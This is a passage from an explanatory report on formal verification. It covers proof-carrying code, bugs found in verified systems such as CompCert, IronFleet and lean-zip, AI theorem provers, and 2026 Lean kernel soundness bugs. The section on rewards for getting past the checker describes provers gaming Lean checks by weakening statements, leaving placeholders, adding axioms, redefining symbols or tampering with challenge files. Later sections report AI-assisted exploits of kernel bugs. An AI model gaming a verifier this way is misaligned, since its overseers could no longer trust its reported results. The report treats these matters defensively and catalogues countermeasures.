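This is also why the scheme does not guarantee that a program does what its user wants. Necula and Lee's packet-filter policy placed no condition on a filter's answer. If the TCP filter had checked for the wrong port number, it would have accepted the wrong packets, and its proof would still have been valid.

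"Safe" meant only what the policy defined it to mean. Necula and Lee's general theorem guarantees that a program never makes a forbidden memory access, but such a program can still run forever. Their packet filters always finished only because the policy banned backward jumps. Necula and Lee left limits on resource use to future work.

A policy can cover more than safety. It may include a postcondition, which is a condition that must be true when the program ends, such as "the answer is yes exactly when the packet is addressed to port 80". But someone has to write a new postcondition for each kind of filter, and users who cannot read postconditions face the specification gap again.

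### Why few hosts demanded proofs

Necula and Lee's 1996 paper won a best-paper award at a major conference on operating systems, but the full scheme was little used, most likely because programmers had to do most of the work while hosts got most of the benefit. Necula and Lee named automating the proofs as one of the most serious obstacles. Loops were the hardest part because a person often had to write the invariants, and most useful programs have loops.

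A compiler can generate many proofs automatically if the source language is already type-safe, but it has to keep track of the types while it rearranges the code to run faster. Condit, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Type-Preserving Compilation for Large-Scale Optimizing Object-Oriented Compilers*, did this in a large, complex compiler with extensive optimizations. But it meant extra work for compiler developers, and most hosts didn't require the proofs.

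Hosts could also use software fault isolation, which required no proofs and reduced speed by only about 25% in the packet-filter experiment, so they had little reason to turn away authors who could not supply a proof. Policies also became harder to write. Necula says in his textbook chapter, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, that there are about 150 proof rules for Java's type system.

A lighter version of the idea did spread. In his chapter, Necula counts the verifiers for Java and Microsoft's .NET as a simple form of proof-carrying code, because the programs they check contain type declarations that make checking easier. The declarations take authors almost no extra work, because the compiler produces them anyway. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the host must also trust whatever translates the program into machine code after the check.

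AI models that write long proofs could greatly reduce the work for code authors. Researchers have also recently adapted the scheme to check the actions of AI agents. The host still needs someone competent to write the policy.

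## Bugs found in verified software

Proof-carrying code usually guaranteed only that a program would stay within its own memory. A few projects have gone much further and proved that a large program does everything its specification requires. The best known are CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, and seL4, the core of an operating system. (Engineers also call this core a kernel, but it is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) Researchers have spent years looking for bugs in these and other verified programs, so there is now good evidence of how reliable such programs are.

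### What the proofs of CompCert and seL4 cover

A compiler bug can make a program misbehave even though its source code is correct. The developers of the C compiler CompCert proved that this cannot happen under two conditions. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) explains that the compiler must succeed in translating the program, and the program must never do anything that the C language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The translated program then has the same observable behavior as the source code. CompCert can therefore crash, or refuse to translate a program, without contradicting the theorem.

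The theorem applies only after a front end has turned ordinary C into a variant called CompCert C. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists this front end among the things a user has to trust, along with the formal description of CompCert C, the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq), the tools that turn Coq's output into a working compiler, and a late step that expands some instructions into actual assembly code. The developers of TELEPERM XS, a platform for safety controls in nuclear plants, use CompCert but strictly avoid its unproved extensions, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026).

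The main seL4 theorem establishes that about 10,000 lines of C behave exactly as the specification describes. For some processors, further proofs extend this to the machine code and show that one application cannot read or change another's data without authorization. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works, and that no attached device overwrites seL4's memory. The confidentiality proof covers only the channels in its hardware model, which leaves out leaks through timing.

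The seL4 project reports no functional defects in its 10,000 lines of verified code since it finished the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. The project benefits from reporting a good record, and code that deals directly with hardware is probably more error-prone anyway, but more than 15 years without a reported functional defect in the verified code is still remarkable.

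### Random programs and eleven compilers

Outsiders ran the best-known test of CompCert. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen et al., 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a number computed from its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the numbers. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the others, that compiler probably had a bug. This works only if a program has a single correct result, so Csmith had to avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behavior in the C standard.

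Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

Six of CompCert's mistranslations came from its unverified front end. One involved the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in parentheses is always 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller and the result should be 1 (true), but the code CompCert produced returned 0. Treating the numbers as unsigned would give this result, because −1 then becomes 4,294,967,295. The verified part of CompCert correctly translated what the front end gave it, but the front end had already changed the program's meaning.

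Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce instructions that don't exist. The assembler, which runs next, rejected them, so no faulty program resulted.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the middle of CompCert, where verified steps rearrange a program to make it faster. They had designed Csmith to concentrate on the middle of a compiler, and had found bugs there in every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, testing that used about six years of processor time had found no mistranslations in the version under development.

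### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on it even when some of them crash or messages go missing. The protocols for this are hard to program correctly. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

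| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

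None of the bugs were in the protocols, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, but protocol bugs are what the proofs were supposed to prevent.

The gap in IronFleet's specification was easy to miss. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a server that doesn't recognize a duplicate "add 1" will add 2. IronFleet's server recognized duplicates, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include handling duplicates, and they added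 a comment to the code to make this clear. Even experts who read the specification could therefore disagree about what "verified" should have meant.

The build tool had a more basic bug. It read the verifier's output only as far as the line giving the number of errors, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. IronFleet also came with a copy of the prover that couldn't start, because some of its files were for a different type of processor. Together, these faults made the tool accept any program, even one with a false assertion. An AI agent that runs a checker and reads its output could make the same mistake.

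Verified code can also fail in ways that its proof doesn't cover. One Verdi function, generated from verified code, ran out of stack memory and crashed when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. Verdi's proofs did not cover memory use.

Most of the 16 bugs were fairly easy to find once the researchers knew where to look. They were concentrated in the few hundred lines where verified and unverified parts meet, and tests aimed mainly at those lines detected 13 of the bugs automatically.

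### When the code and the proof share a mistake

Fonseca and colleagues explain the success of the verified parts by noting that a bug survives there only if the developers make one mistake in the code and another, in the specification or the verifier, that hides the first. This should be rare if the two mistakes are independent.

Code and the formal model used to verify it are less likely to be independent when the same person or AI writes both. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes an engine, written by an AI agent, that translates programs into machine code while they run. Two bugs survived its proof at first because the formal model of the machine contained the same overly optimistic assumptions as the code. One concerned the memory in which a processor keeps recently used instructions, and the other the range of available memory addresses. The developers then asked an agent based on a different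 AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found both problems in minutes. When they corrected the formal model, the proofs of the existing code failed, which showed them what to fix.

Ordinary testing can expose this kind of problem too. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) reports that a compiler written with Claude Code stored values in a part of the processor that Apple's macOS reserves. The bug appeared when a test program gave the wrong result. A proof could easily have missed it, because the formal model described the processor but not the operating system.

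### The lean-zip proofs

Compression software is a common target for attackers because it opens files from strangers. In February 2026, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reported that Claude had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with minimal human guidance. The new version, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude proved what de Moura called "key properties" of it. The project took about 660 Claude Code sessions over two months, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026).

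The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than 1 gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) with lean-zip, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns exactly the original data. De Moura explains that Claude needed some size limit to complete the proof and chose one that was sufficient. The limit doesn't reflect anything about compression, and a later version of the theorem lets the user set it.

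This is a strong guarantee, since no set of tests could cover every possible input. But it doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the original. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it, just as a routine that returns nothing can satisfy a careless specification for sorting. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way. Other theorems cover individual parts of the library, such as its error-detecting checksum.

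### 105.8 million attempts to break it

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes using a Claude agent to attack lean-zip. The blogger first removed all theorems, specifications and documentation, in case the agent gave up early on learning that the code was verified. The remaining version of the library contained no C code from the original zlib.

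The agent mainly used fuzzing, running a program on many automatically varied inputs and watching for failures. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105,823,818 executions. It also wrote 48 malicious files modeled on known attacks against zlib and used several tools that detect memory errors.

The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes of memory. It kept this total in a 64-bit number, which starts again from 0 after reaching 2⁶⁴ − 1. If *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total should have been 2⁶⁴ + 23, but the runtime stored it as 23 and reserved only 23 bytes. It then let the program copy far more data into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. An attacker could trigger this with a 156-byte ZIP file whose header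 falsely listed the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes.

The second bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, the part that reads the headers of ZIP files. If the header of a tiny file gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the parser requested that much memory and the program crashed. The standard unzip program avoids this by comparing the size in the header with the actual size of the file. Nobody had proved any theorems about the parser, even in the original version of lean-zip.

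Both malicious files exploited the parser's failure to check the claimed size. A proof that the parser never requests more memory than the file could justify would have exposed that failure and protected lean-zip from both files. It would not have protected other Lean programs from the runtime bug, which was in every version of Lean 4 until Lean (2026) released a fix on April 14. The runtime bug was not in Lean's kernel, though the kernel has had other bugs.

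The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but this is weak evidence that the theorems helped. The tools it used mostly detect crashes and memory errors, not incorrectly decompressed data. The agent attributed the lack of memory errors to Lean's type system and its restrictions on recursion, which also apply to unverified Lean programs. The archive parser supports this explanation, because it had no theorems and also had no memory errors of its own.

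### Was it a bug in proved code?

Programmers on the forum Hacker News objected to the blog post's title. Neither bug contradicted anything Claude had proved, and fixing the runtime would remove the overflow without changing lean-zip or its proofs. One commenter compared the title to announcing a bug in a program "proved" correct by a test suite, when the bug was in a file the tests didn't cover.

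The blogger replied that the whole running program is a fair target. If an overflow lets someone steal your bitcoins, you will take little comfort in learning that the fault was in the runtime, especially if the seller advertised the software as verified. Another commenter pointed out that the two sides meant different things by "the program". Programmers mean the code written for that program, while users mean everything that runs.

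The objection is right about the proofs, and a reader could easily take the title to mean that Lean had accepted a false theorem. But the title was also a response to how Lean's developers described the work. In February, de Moura wrote that Claude had proved key properties. By late March, slides by de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, said that Claude had "proved that the code is correct", and "for every possible input", although the theorem still had a size limit. In June, two months after the blog post, slides from Lean (2026) still said "proved the code correct". Someone who heard only these later descriptions would have no reason to suspect that part of the library had no proofs.

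A similar dispute arose over libcrux and hpke-rs, two verified cryptography libraries from CE Labs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reported 13 vulnerabilities in them, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) quotes the company's reply that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Kobeissi places nine of the vulnerabilities in unverified code, so those nine don't contradict the company's reply.

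### Why a non-expert cannot see the boundary

In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a talk about seL4, Andronick warns that "verified" can mean anything from a check that a program never divides by zero to a proof of everything it does. Two projects can also prove the same property under different assumptions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification in one branch of cryptography, concludes that what a user has to trust depends on both the system and the method used to verify it.

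The boundary between proved and unproved code can also fall within a single task. When someone opens a ZIP file with lean-zip, the archive parser reads the header, the decompressor restores the data, and the runtime provides memory for both. Only the decompressor had proofs, but the user sees one program. In other cases the boundary depends on settings. Some configurations of seL4, including one that uses several processor cores at once, have no proof but are still called seL4, and users have found bugs in them.

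To give a useful answer about whether a program is verified, an AI agent would have to find out which functions the theorems mention and which code the program runs that no theorem mentions. An agent that reads only the project's announcement may accurately repeat that the code is proved correct, but that doesn't necessarily help the person asking.

### What a statement of coverage should contain

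seL4 provides a good model, partly because its list of assumptions doesn't depend entirely on somebody's memory. As seL4 Discourse's *Which code is verified?* explains, the developers list every point at which other software can call seL4. The prover then requires each function that can run from there to have either a proof or an explicit assumption. If a function has neither, the whole proof fails. Lean makes no such demand of a program. It checks the theorems that somebody has written, and a function with no theorems causes no error, which is how lean-zip's archive parser could go unnoticed.

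A statement that a non-expert could use would include:

- the exact version and settings that the proof covers
- what the theorems guarantee, in ordinary language, including any limits
- which parts have no proof, especially those that handle files or messages from strangers
- what the proof assumes about the compiler, the runtime, the operating system and the hardware
- who has tested the unproved parts and the assumptions, and what they found

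For lean-zip in early April 2026, it might have read: "If you compress less than 1 gibibyte of data and decompress the result, you will get the original data back, as long as Lean's compiler and runtime work correctly and the computer has enough memory. This guarantee does not cover files compressed by other programs. The code that opens ZIP archives has no proof." Someone who only wanted to back up their own data would find this reassuring, while someone who wanted to open ZIP files from strangers would learn that the guarantee didn't cover that use.

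The statement could still be wrong, particularly if the AI that wrote the program also wrote the statement. Someone who cannot read the proof can at least have parts of it tested. Fonseca and colleagues suggest deliberately breaking a program to see whether verification then fails. If the statement guarantees that a server ignores duplicate requests, an agent can disable that feature and run the verifier again. IronFleet would have passed this second run too, which would have shown that its proof didn't cover duplicates.

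## AI models that write proofs for a checker

The work of writing proofs probably kept proof-carrying code rare, and AI models can now do much of that work cheaply. A kernel can check their proofs, but the theorem it checks must be the one somebody asked about. A model that only has to get past a checker may find ways to do so without proving that theorem.

### Propose, check, revise

A model often fails to write a correct formal proof on its first attempt. It runs Lean on its draft, and Lean returns error messages that show where the draft fails. The model then revises the draft and runs Lean again.

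Suppose the statement is that *n* − 1 + 1 = *n* for every natural number *n* greater than 0. In its first draft, the model might have Lean calculate both sides. Lean can't do that without a value for *n*, so it returns an error. The model might then try a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, which uses the fact that *n* is greater than 0, and Lean would accept the proof. Without "greater than 0", the statement would be false, and no draft would work. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0, which makes the left side 1 when *n* is 0. The model could then prove that the statement is false.

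*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 post by a researcher at the software-verification company Galois, describes using this loop to formalize about half of an old research paper. People find Lean arduous because it is so strict, but the researcher thought the strictness helped the agent by giving it detailed feedback. The worst mistakes were conceptual errors that produced no error message. More than 60% of the Lean code was definitions, and the loop corrects only the mistakes that Lean can detect.

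Newer systems run the same loop for much longer. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Its agent can test up to 32 candidate steps in Lean at once. It proved 83.4% of 2,012 test problems on the first attempt and 94.2% after restarting failed attempts from their saved work. Checking in Lean took about 9% of the running time, and the model's text generation took 86%.

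### Open problems in mathematics

In May 2026, Google DeepMind published a large test of this method on problems with no known solution. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

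The agent keeps a collection of proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but still contain placeholders. One set of models revises the sketches and another ranks them by how promising they look. The agent tends to develop the highest-ranked ones. It can also pass individual gaps to AlphaProof, a specialized prover. The search ends when a sketch has no placeholders and passes the final checks. A basic agent that alternated between writing and checking solved the same Erdős problems, but it cost more on the hardest ones.

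Three months later, a simple agent did much better on the same OEIS conjectures. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave general-purpose models a command line, a text editor and a budget of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492. Opus 4.8 was about three months newer than the main model in DeepMind's agent, so the simpler design may not explain the difference. With a budget of $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of 100 conjectures chosen at random.

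One of the conjectures is that when 1², 2², and so on up to *n*² are divided by *n*, the remainders add up to at most (*n*² − 1)/2, rounded down. For *n* = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, and the limit is 12. A model proved this for every *n* at a cost of $86. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention, and for 47% of them the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no references or links.

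Costs look lower when they leave out failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each conjecture it resolved, but most failed attempts probably used the full $50 budget, which would put the total above $100 per solution. DeepMind's published costs also cover only successful attempts and leave out the cost of AlphaProof, according to *h1* (2026), which compares a later system with DeepMind's.

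*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports failures. It tested five models on 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per model for each problem. The problems were chosen because a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none. Including its failed attempts, Astra's solutions cost roughly $10,000 each.

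A kernel makes this kind of search practical even when few attempts succeed, because nobody has to read the failures. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites an earlier DeepMind project on Erdős problems in which only 13 of 200 graded solutions (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". Those 200 solutions had no formal proofs, so somebody had to find the 13 among them.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Models can produce far longer proofs when the mathematics is already known. According to Hales, an AI system formalizing the prime number theorem in September 2025 still needed human guidance whenever it got stuck. In August 2026, Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the 13-million-line proof, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. They produced about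 six billion tokens (pieces of words). Humans wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, but contributed no other mathematics or Lean code.

In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that stores each intermediate theorem separately and records which other theorems its proof uses. An agent could prove one theorem by assuming others that nobody had proved yet, so many agents could work in parallel.

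In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it. The paper gives several examples, including one from the last day, when one agent approved a false lemma and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. A false lemma would have wasted the agents' time, but the kernel would not have accepted a proof of it.

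When the platform marked the whole theorem "Proved", a Claude agent warned readers not to call it formalized yet. The platform had checked each proof separately and treated the theorems used in it as true. If theorem A uses B and B uses A, both can pass though neither has been proved. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as a single Lean project. Comparator, the tool that tests a proof against a trusted statement, accepted the result, and so did nanoda, a second kernel written in a different programming language.

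The project also derived the theorem as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, so an error in the agents' own definitions could not have weakened the final result. But many of the intermediate theorems are restricted versions of famous results, and the project warns in its documentation against citing them as the general theorems.

### Programs with a supplied specification

Models have improved even faster at proving that programs meet a specification someone else has written. The table compares EUREKA's scores from November 2026 with results other researchers published earlier that year.

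| Test | What the model receives | Best general-purpose model, earlier | Best specially trained prover, earlier | EUREKA | EUREKA's average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA (189 tasks) | Program and specification | 19.6% | 68.8% | 99.5% | $0.06 |
| AlgoVeri (77 tasks) | Specification only | 18.2% | 62.3% | 100% | $0.09 |
| NTP4VC (600 tasks) | Formulas that must be true for a program to be correct | 1.7% | 3.0% | 97.5% | $0.10 |

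The older general-purpose models could make up to 128 separate attempts at each VERINA and AlgoVeri task. Every agent in the comparison that used Lean's feedback to revise its proofs, including one from 2025, scored at least 84.7% on VERINA. This suggests that revising proofs with feedback accounts for much of the improvement. Some of the test problems may also have been in the newer models' training data.

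EUREKA proved that the one remaining VERINA task and nine of the NTP4VC formulas were false as written. The VERINA specification was missing a condition that its theorem needed.

The best systems now score too high on these tests for the results to distinguish them. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) built a harder test for EasyProver, a system that had already proved or refuted every problem in VERINA. An AI agent wrote solutions to programming exercises in the language Rust, a tool translated them into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about them. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements within 30 minutes each. The rest may not all be failures, because the researchers also asked for some false statements.

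The translated programs were harder because they behave like real software. A proof about 32-bit numbers has to show that a sum never becomes too large to store, which isn't a concern with ordinary whole numbers. The proof also has to rule out dividing by zero and reading past the end of a list.

### Rewards for getting past the checker

Developers often train provers by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many proofs and earns a reward for each one the checker accepts. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025), the pseudonymous developer of the proof-checking tool SafeVerify, points out that if the checker has a flaw, a model that makes enough attempts is likely to find it by chance. The reward then makes the model more likely to exploit the flaw again, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

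Prompts can create the same pressure. An agent told only to make a file compile can weaken the theorem, leave a placeholder or add the desired conclusion as an axiom. EUREKA told its agents that every statement was provable and that they should keep going until they had a verified proof. Ten statements in the software tests were false, but EUREKA accepted no proofs of them because it relied on Comparator's verdict, not the agents' reports.

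In 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, produced a supposed proof of a competition theorem. The theorem says that if non-negative numbers multiply to 1, their sum is at least as large as the number of numbers. For example, 2 and ½ multiply to 1 and add up to 2.5, which is more than 2. The theorem is true, but the proof left an important step unfinished. Because of a bug, the front end of the proof checker Lean dropped the theorem without reporting an error, so the theorem had not been proved in Lean. DeepSeek's training pipeline had treated the absence of errors as success.

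Rute (2025) explains in *A better Lean checker* that lean4checker, which people suggested DeepSeek should have used, would not have been enough. This tool runs the finished results through the kernel again. It would have found nothing wrong with the results it received, and it didn't check whether the theorem was among them. Rute was also concerned that ordinary tactics had triggered the bug, because people had previously thought that a theorem could bypass the kernel only if someone wrote special code to manipulate Lean.

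GasStationManager tried using models as a second check. Without access to Lean, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 both noticed the unfinished step in the faulty proof. But they also rejected a valid proof because they could not follow its tactics, so their objections were not reliable either.

GasStationManager also suggested including false theorems in the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker must be faulty. This test might miss some flaws, since a model may not seriously attempt to prove a statement that is obviously false. Developers who discard every model caught this way might also end up with one that cheats only on true theorems.

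### What each defence catches

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on placeholders | Steps that the prover marked as unfinished | Added axioms, altered statements, missing theorems |
| Axiom audit | Axioms that the poser did not permit, including the one that a placeholder adds | Altered statements |
| Kernel replay | Invalid proofs, including results that bypassed the kernel the first time | Added axioms, altered statements, missing theorems |
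| Comparator | All of the above, and any difference between the theorem posed and the theorem proved | Mistakes in the theorem posed |

An axiom audit lists everything that a proof assumes without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so an extra one is a warning sign. An audit also reveals proofs that rely on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, which require more trust but are not necessarily wrong. GasStationManager found 11 of these among the published solutions of another model, Kimina-Prover. The audit should not depend on Lean's own command for listing axioms, because code in an untrusted file can change what that command displays.

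Rute gives an example that passes the first three checks. A file can redefine the plus sign to mean multiplication and then prove that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is complete, needs no extra axioms and passes kernel replay. Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

Comparator catches this because it compares every definition the theorem uses with the one in the poser's challenge file, where the plus sign means addition. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool builds both the challenge file and the prover's solution in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the rest of the computer.

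The sandbox is necessary because compiling a Lean file can run any code the file contains. Users should also not compile the solution themselves before running Comparator, since the solution could secretly alter the challenge file. In a December 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Rute thought AI at the time probably could not carry out such an attack. A year later, that assumption is risky, and the problem is easy to avoid. Adamczewski let only the text of a proof leave the agent's environment, then compiled and checked it in two other environments, none of which had internet access.

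### What the poser has to fix in advance

With these checks in place, the poser doesn't have to trust the model or anything that appears only inside its proof. But before the model starts, the poser has to fix the theorem's statement, every definition it depends on, the version of the library that supplies them, and the list of permitted axioms. The poser must also choose the kernel and keep the model away from the machine that runs the final check.

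Some problems leave part of the statement for the prover to fill in, which gives the prover new ways to cheat. Reservoir gives the example of a challenge to settle the Riemann hypothesis by supplying an answer and proving that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The poser expects "true" or "false", but a prover could supply the Riemann hypothesis itself as the answer. The proof would then be trivial, and Comparator would accept it. The poser can prevent this by accepting only a proof of the original statement or of its negation, as Adamczewski did.

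When the prover also writes a program, the poser has to restrict what kind of program counts. In the discussion that Rute started, another user described an exercise that asks for a function that takes a number and returns a larger prime. Someone could meet the formal requirement in Lean with a function that runs forever. SafeVerify rejects functions that use the feature that allows this. But Reservoir's *SafeVerify* says the tool doesn't look for instructions that make the compiler replace a function with different code. Unless the poser bans these separately, the computer may run a different program from the one the proof is about.

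A principal who cannot read Lean might have an AI extract the challenge file from the finished proof. If the AI has proved the wrong theorem, Comparator will still report a match, because the challenge file will contain the same wrong theorem. Henrik Böving called extracting the file this way "an easy trap" in an October 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive.

When a model resolves a conjecture, that can be a reason to recheck the formal statement. Adamczewski expects conjectures with faulty formal statements to be easier to resolve than correctly stated ones. If so, faulty statements will be more common among the conjectures a model resolves than in the whole collection. DeepMind had a person review the statements of all 44 OEIS conjectures that its agent resolved, which took far less work than reviewing all 492. The reviewer found no errors.

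## The Lean kernel: bugs found by AI and kernels proved correct

Comparator is only as reliable as the kernels it runs. For years this was a minor worry with Lean, because people had found very few soundness bugs in its kernel, meaning bugs that can make it accept a false theorem. But in July and August 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least eight, most of which people had found using AI models. By October, Lean came with four extra kernels, two of which had proofs about their own code.

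### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The developers fixed the first of these bugs on July 22. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026). A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect people who checked untrusted proofs with comparator.

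The next bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture, now nearly a century old, states that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean project, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the conjecture. The proof had no placeholders, and Lean listed no axioms for it. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the independent kernel that had become Lean's main outside check.

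Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug and reduced it to a short proof of False, a statement that has no valid proof. Every statement follows from False, so a kernel that accepts one proof of it can be made to accept a proof of any statement. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, uses the same bug to prove that 0 = 1. That proof also passed an axiom audit and a kernel replay.

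De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the Collatz proof needed two unrelated bugs. The first was in how Lean handles data types, which people define by listing the ways to build their values. For example, a tree can be a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is "nested" because the tree type appears inside the list type. The kernel handles a nested definition by generating a simpler auxiliary type. But some types take an argument that their contents never use. Such an argument disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked it, and someone could hide a meaningless expression in it.

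nanoda did check that argument, but it had a bug of its own. An expression that takes one part out of a structured value, such as the first half of a pair, names the type of structure it expects. nanoda didn't verify this name, so it could mistake one kind of value for another, much as Special J's false rule did. The Collatz proof put an expression that the old nanoda would accept in the one place where the official kernel didn't look.

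Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. Jeremy Chen had separately reported the nanoda bug, and its fix was already a week old, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. A principal who hears that two kernels accepted a proof should also ask which versions were used. Comparator alone did not prevent exploitation of the Lean bug, according to the notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026).

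It is unclear how the AI came to combine the two bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. A model is unlikely to exploit the kernel bug by accident while writing an ordinary proof, because Lean's front end rejects the bad expression. To exploit it, someone has to write a program that bypasses the front end and sends the definition straight to the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), one of Lean's developers, reports seeing no case of an AI agent trying to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to, only publicity stunts made to look like one.

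### The August bug hunt

According to Brossard, de Moura expected more such cases and said that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for bugs with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. The search led to six fixes. The notes for version 4.33.0 class three as fixes for soundness bugs, one for a possible soundness bug and two for other mistakes (Lean, 2026). Only one of the bugs could have deceived someone who used comparator with the official kernel alone, and nanoda caught all six.

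Version 4.33.1, released on August 21, fixed three more ways to prove False, which Lean (2026) describes in its release notes.

One bug involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. The test is designed never to accept unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to recognize equal ones. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal. If it had matched *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, it treated *a* and *c* as equal too, even when the test would have failed on that pair. The result of a comparison could therefore depend on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier. An OpenAI agent built two exploits that used this behavior to give a type of data a computation rule that contradicted the rule's own description.

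Another bug was in the test for whether something is a proposition. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. The statement "some natural number is less than 2" has one proof that uses 0 and another that uses 1. If someone could extract the number from each proof, they could show that 0 = 1, so the kernel has to prevent this. But when the test was inconclusive, the kernel treated the thing being tested as a non-proposition and allowed the extraction. The developers corrected the test, then had to fix a copy of the old code in another part of the kernel.

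The third bug was in Lean's runtime, like the overflow that an agent had found in April while attacking lean-zip. The runtime counts how many places use each object so that it can reuse the object's memory once nothing uses it. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a program could push this 32-bit counter past its maximum. The runtime would then reuse memory that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could use the resulting corruption to prove False.

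| Bug in the official kernel or its runtime | Release with the fix | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
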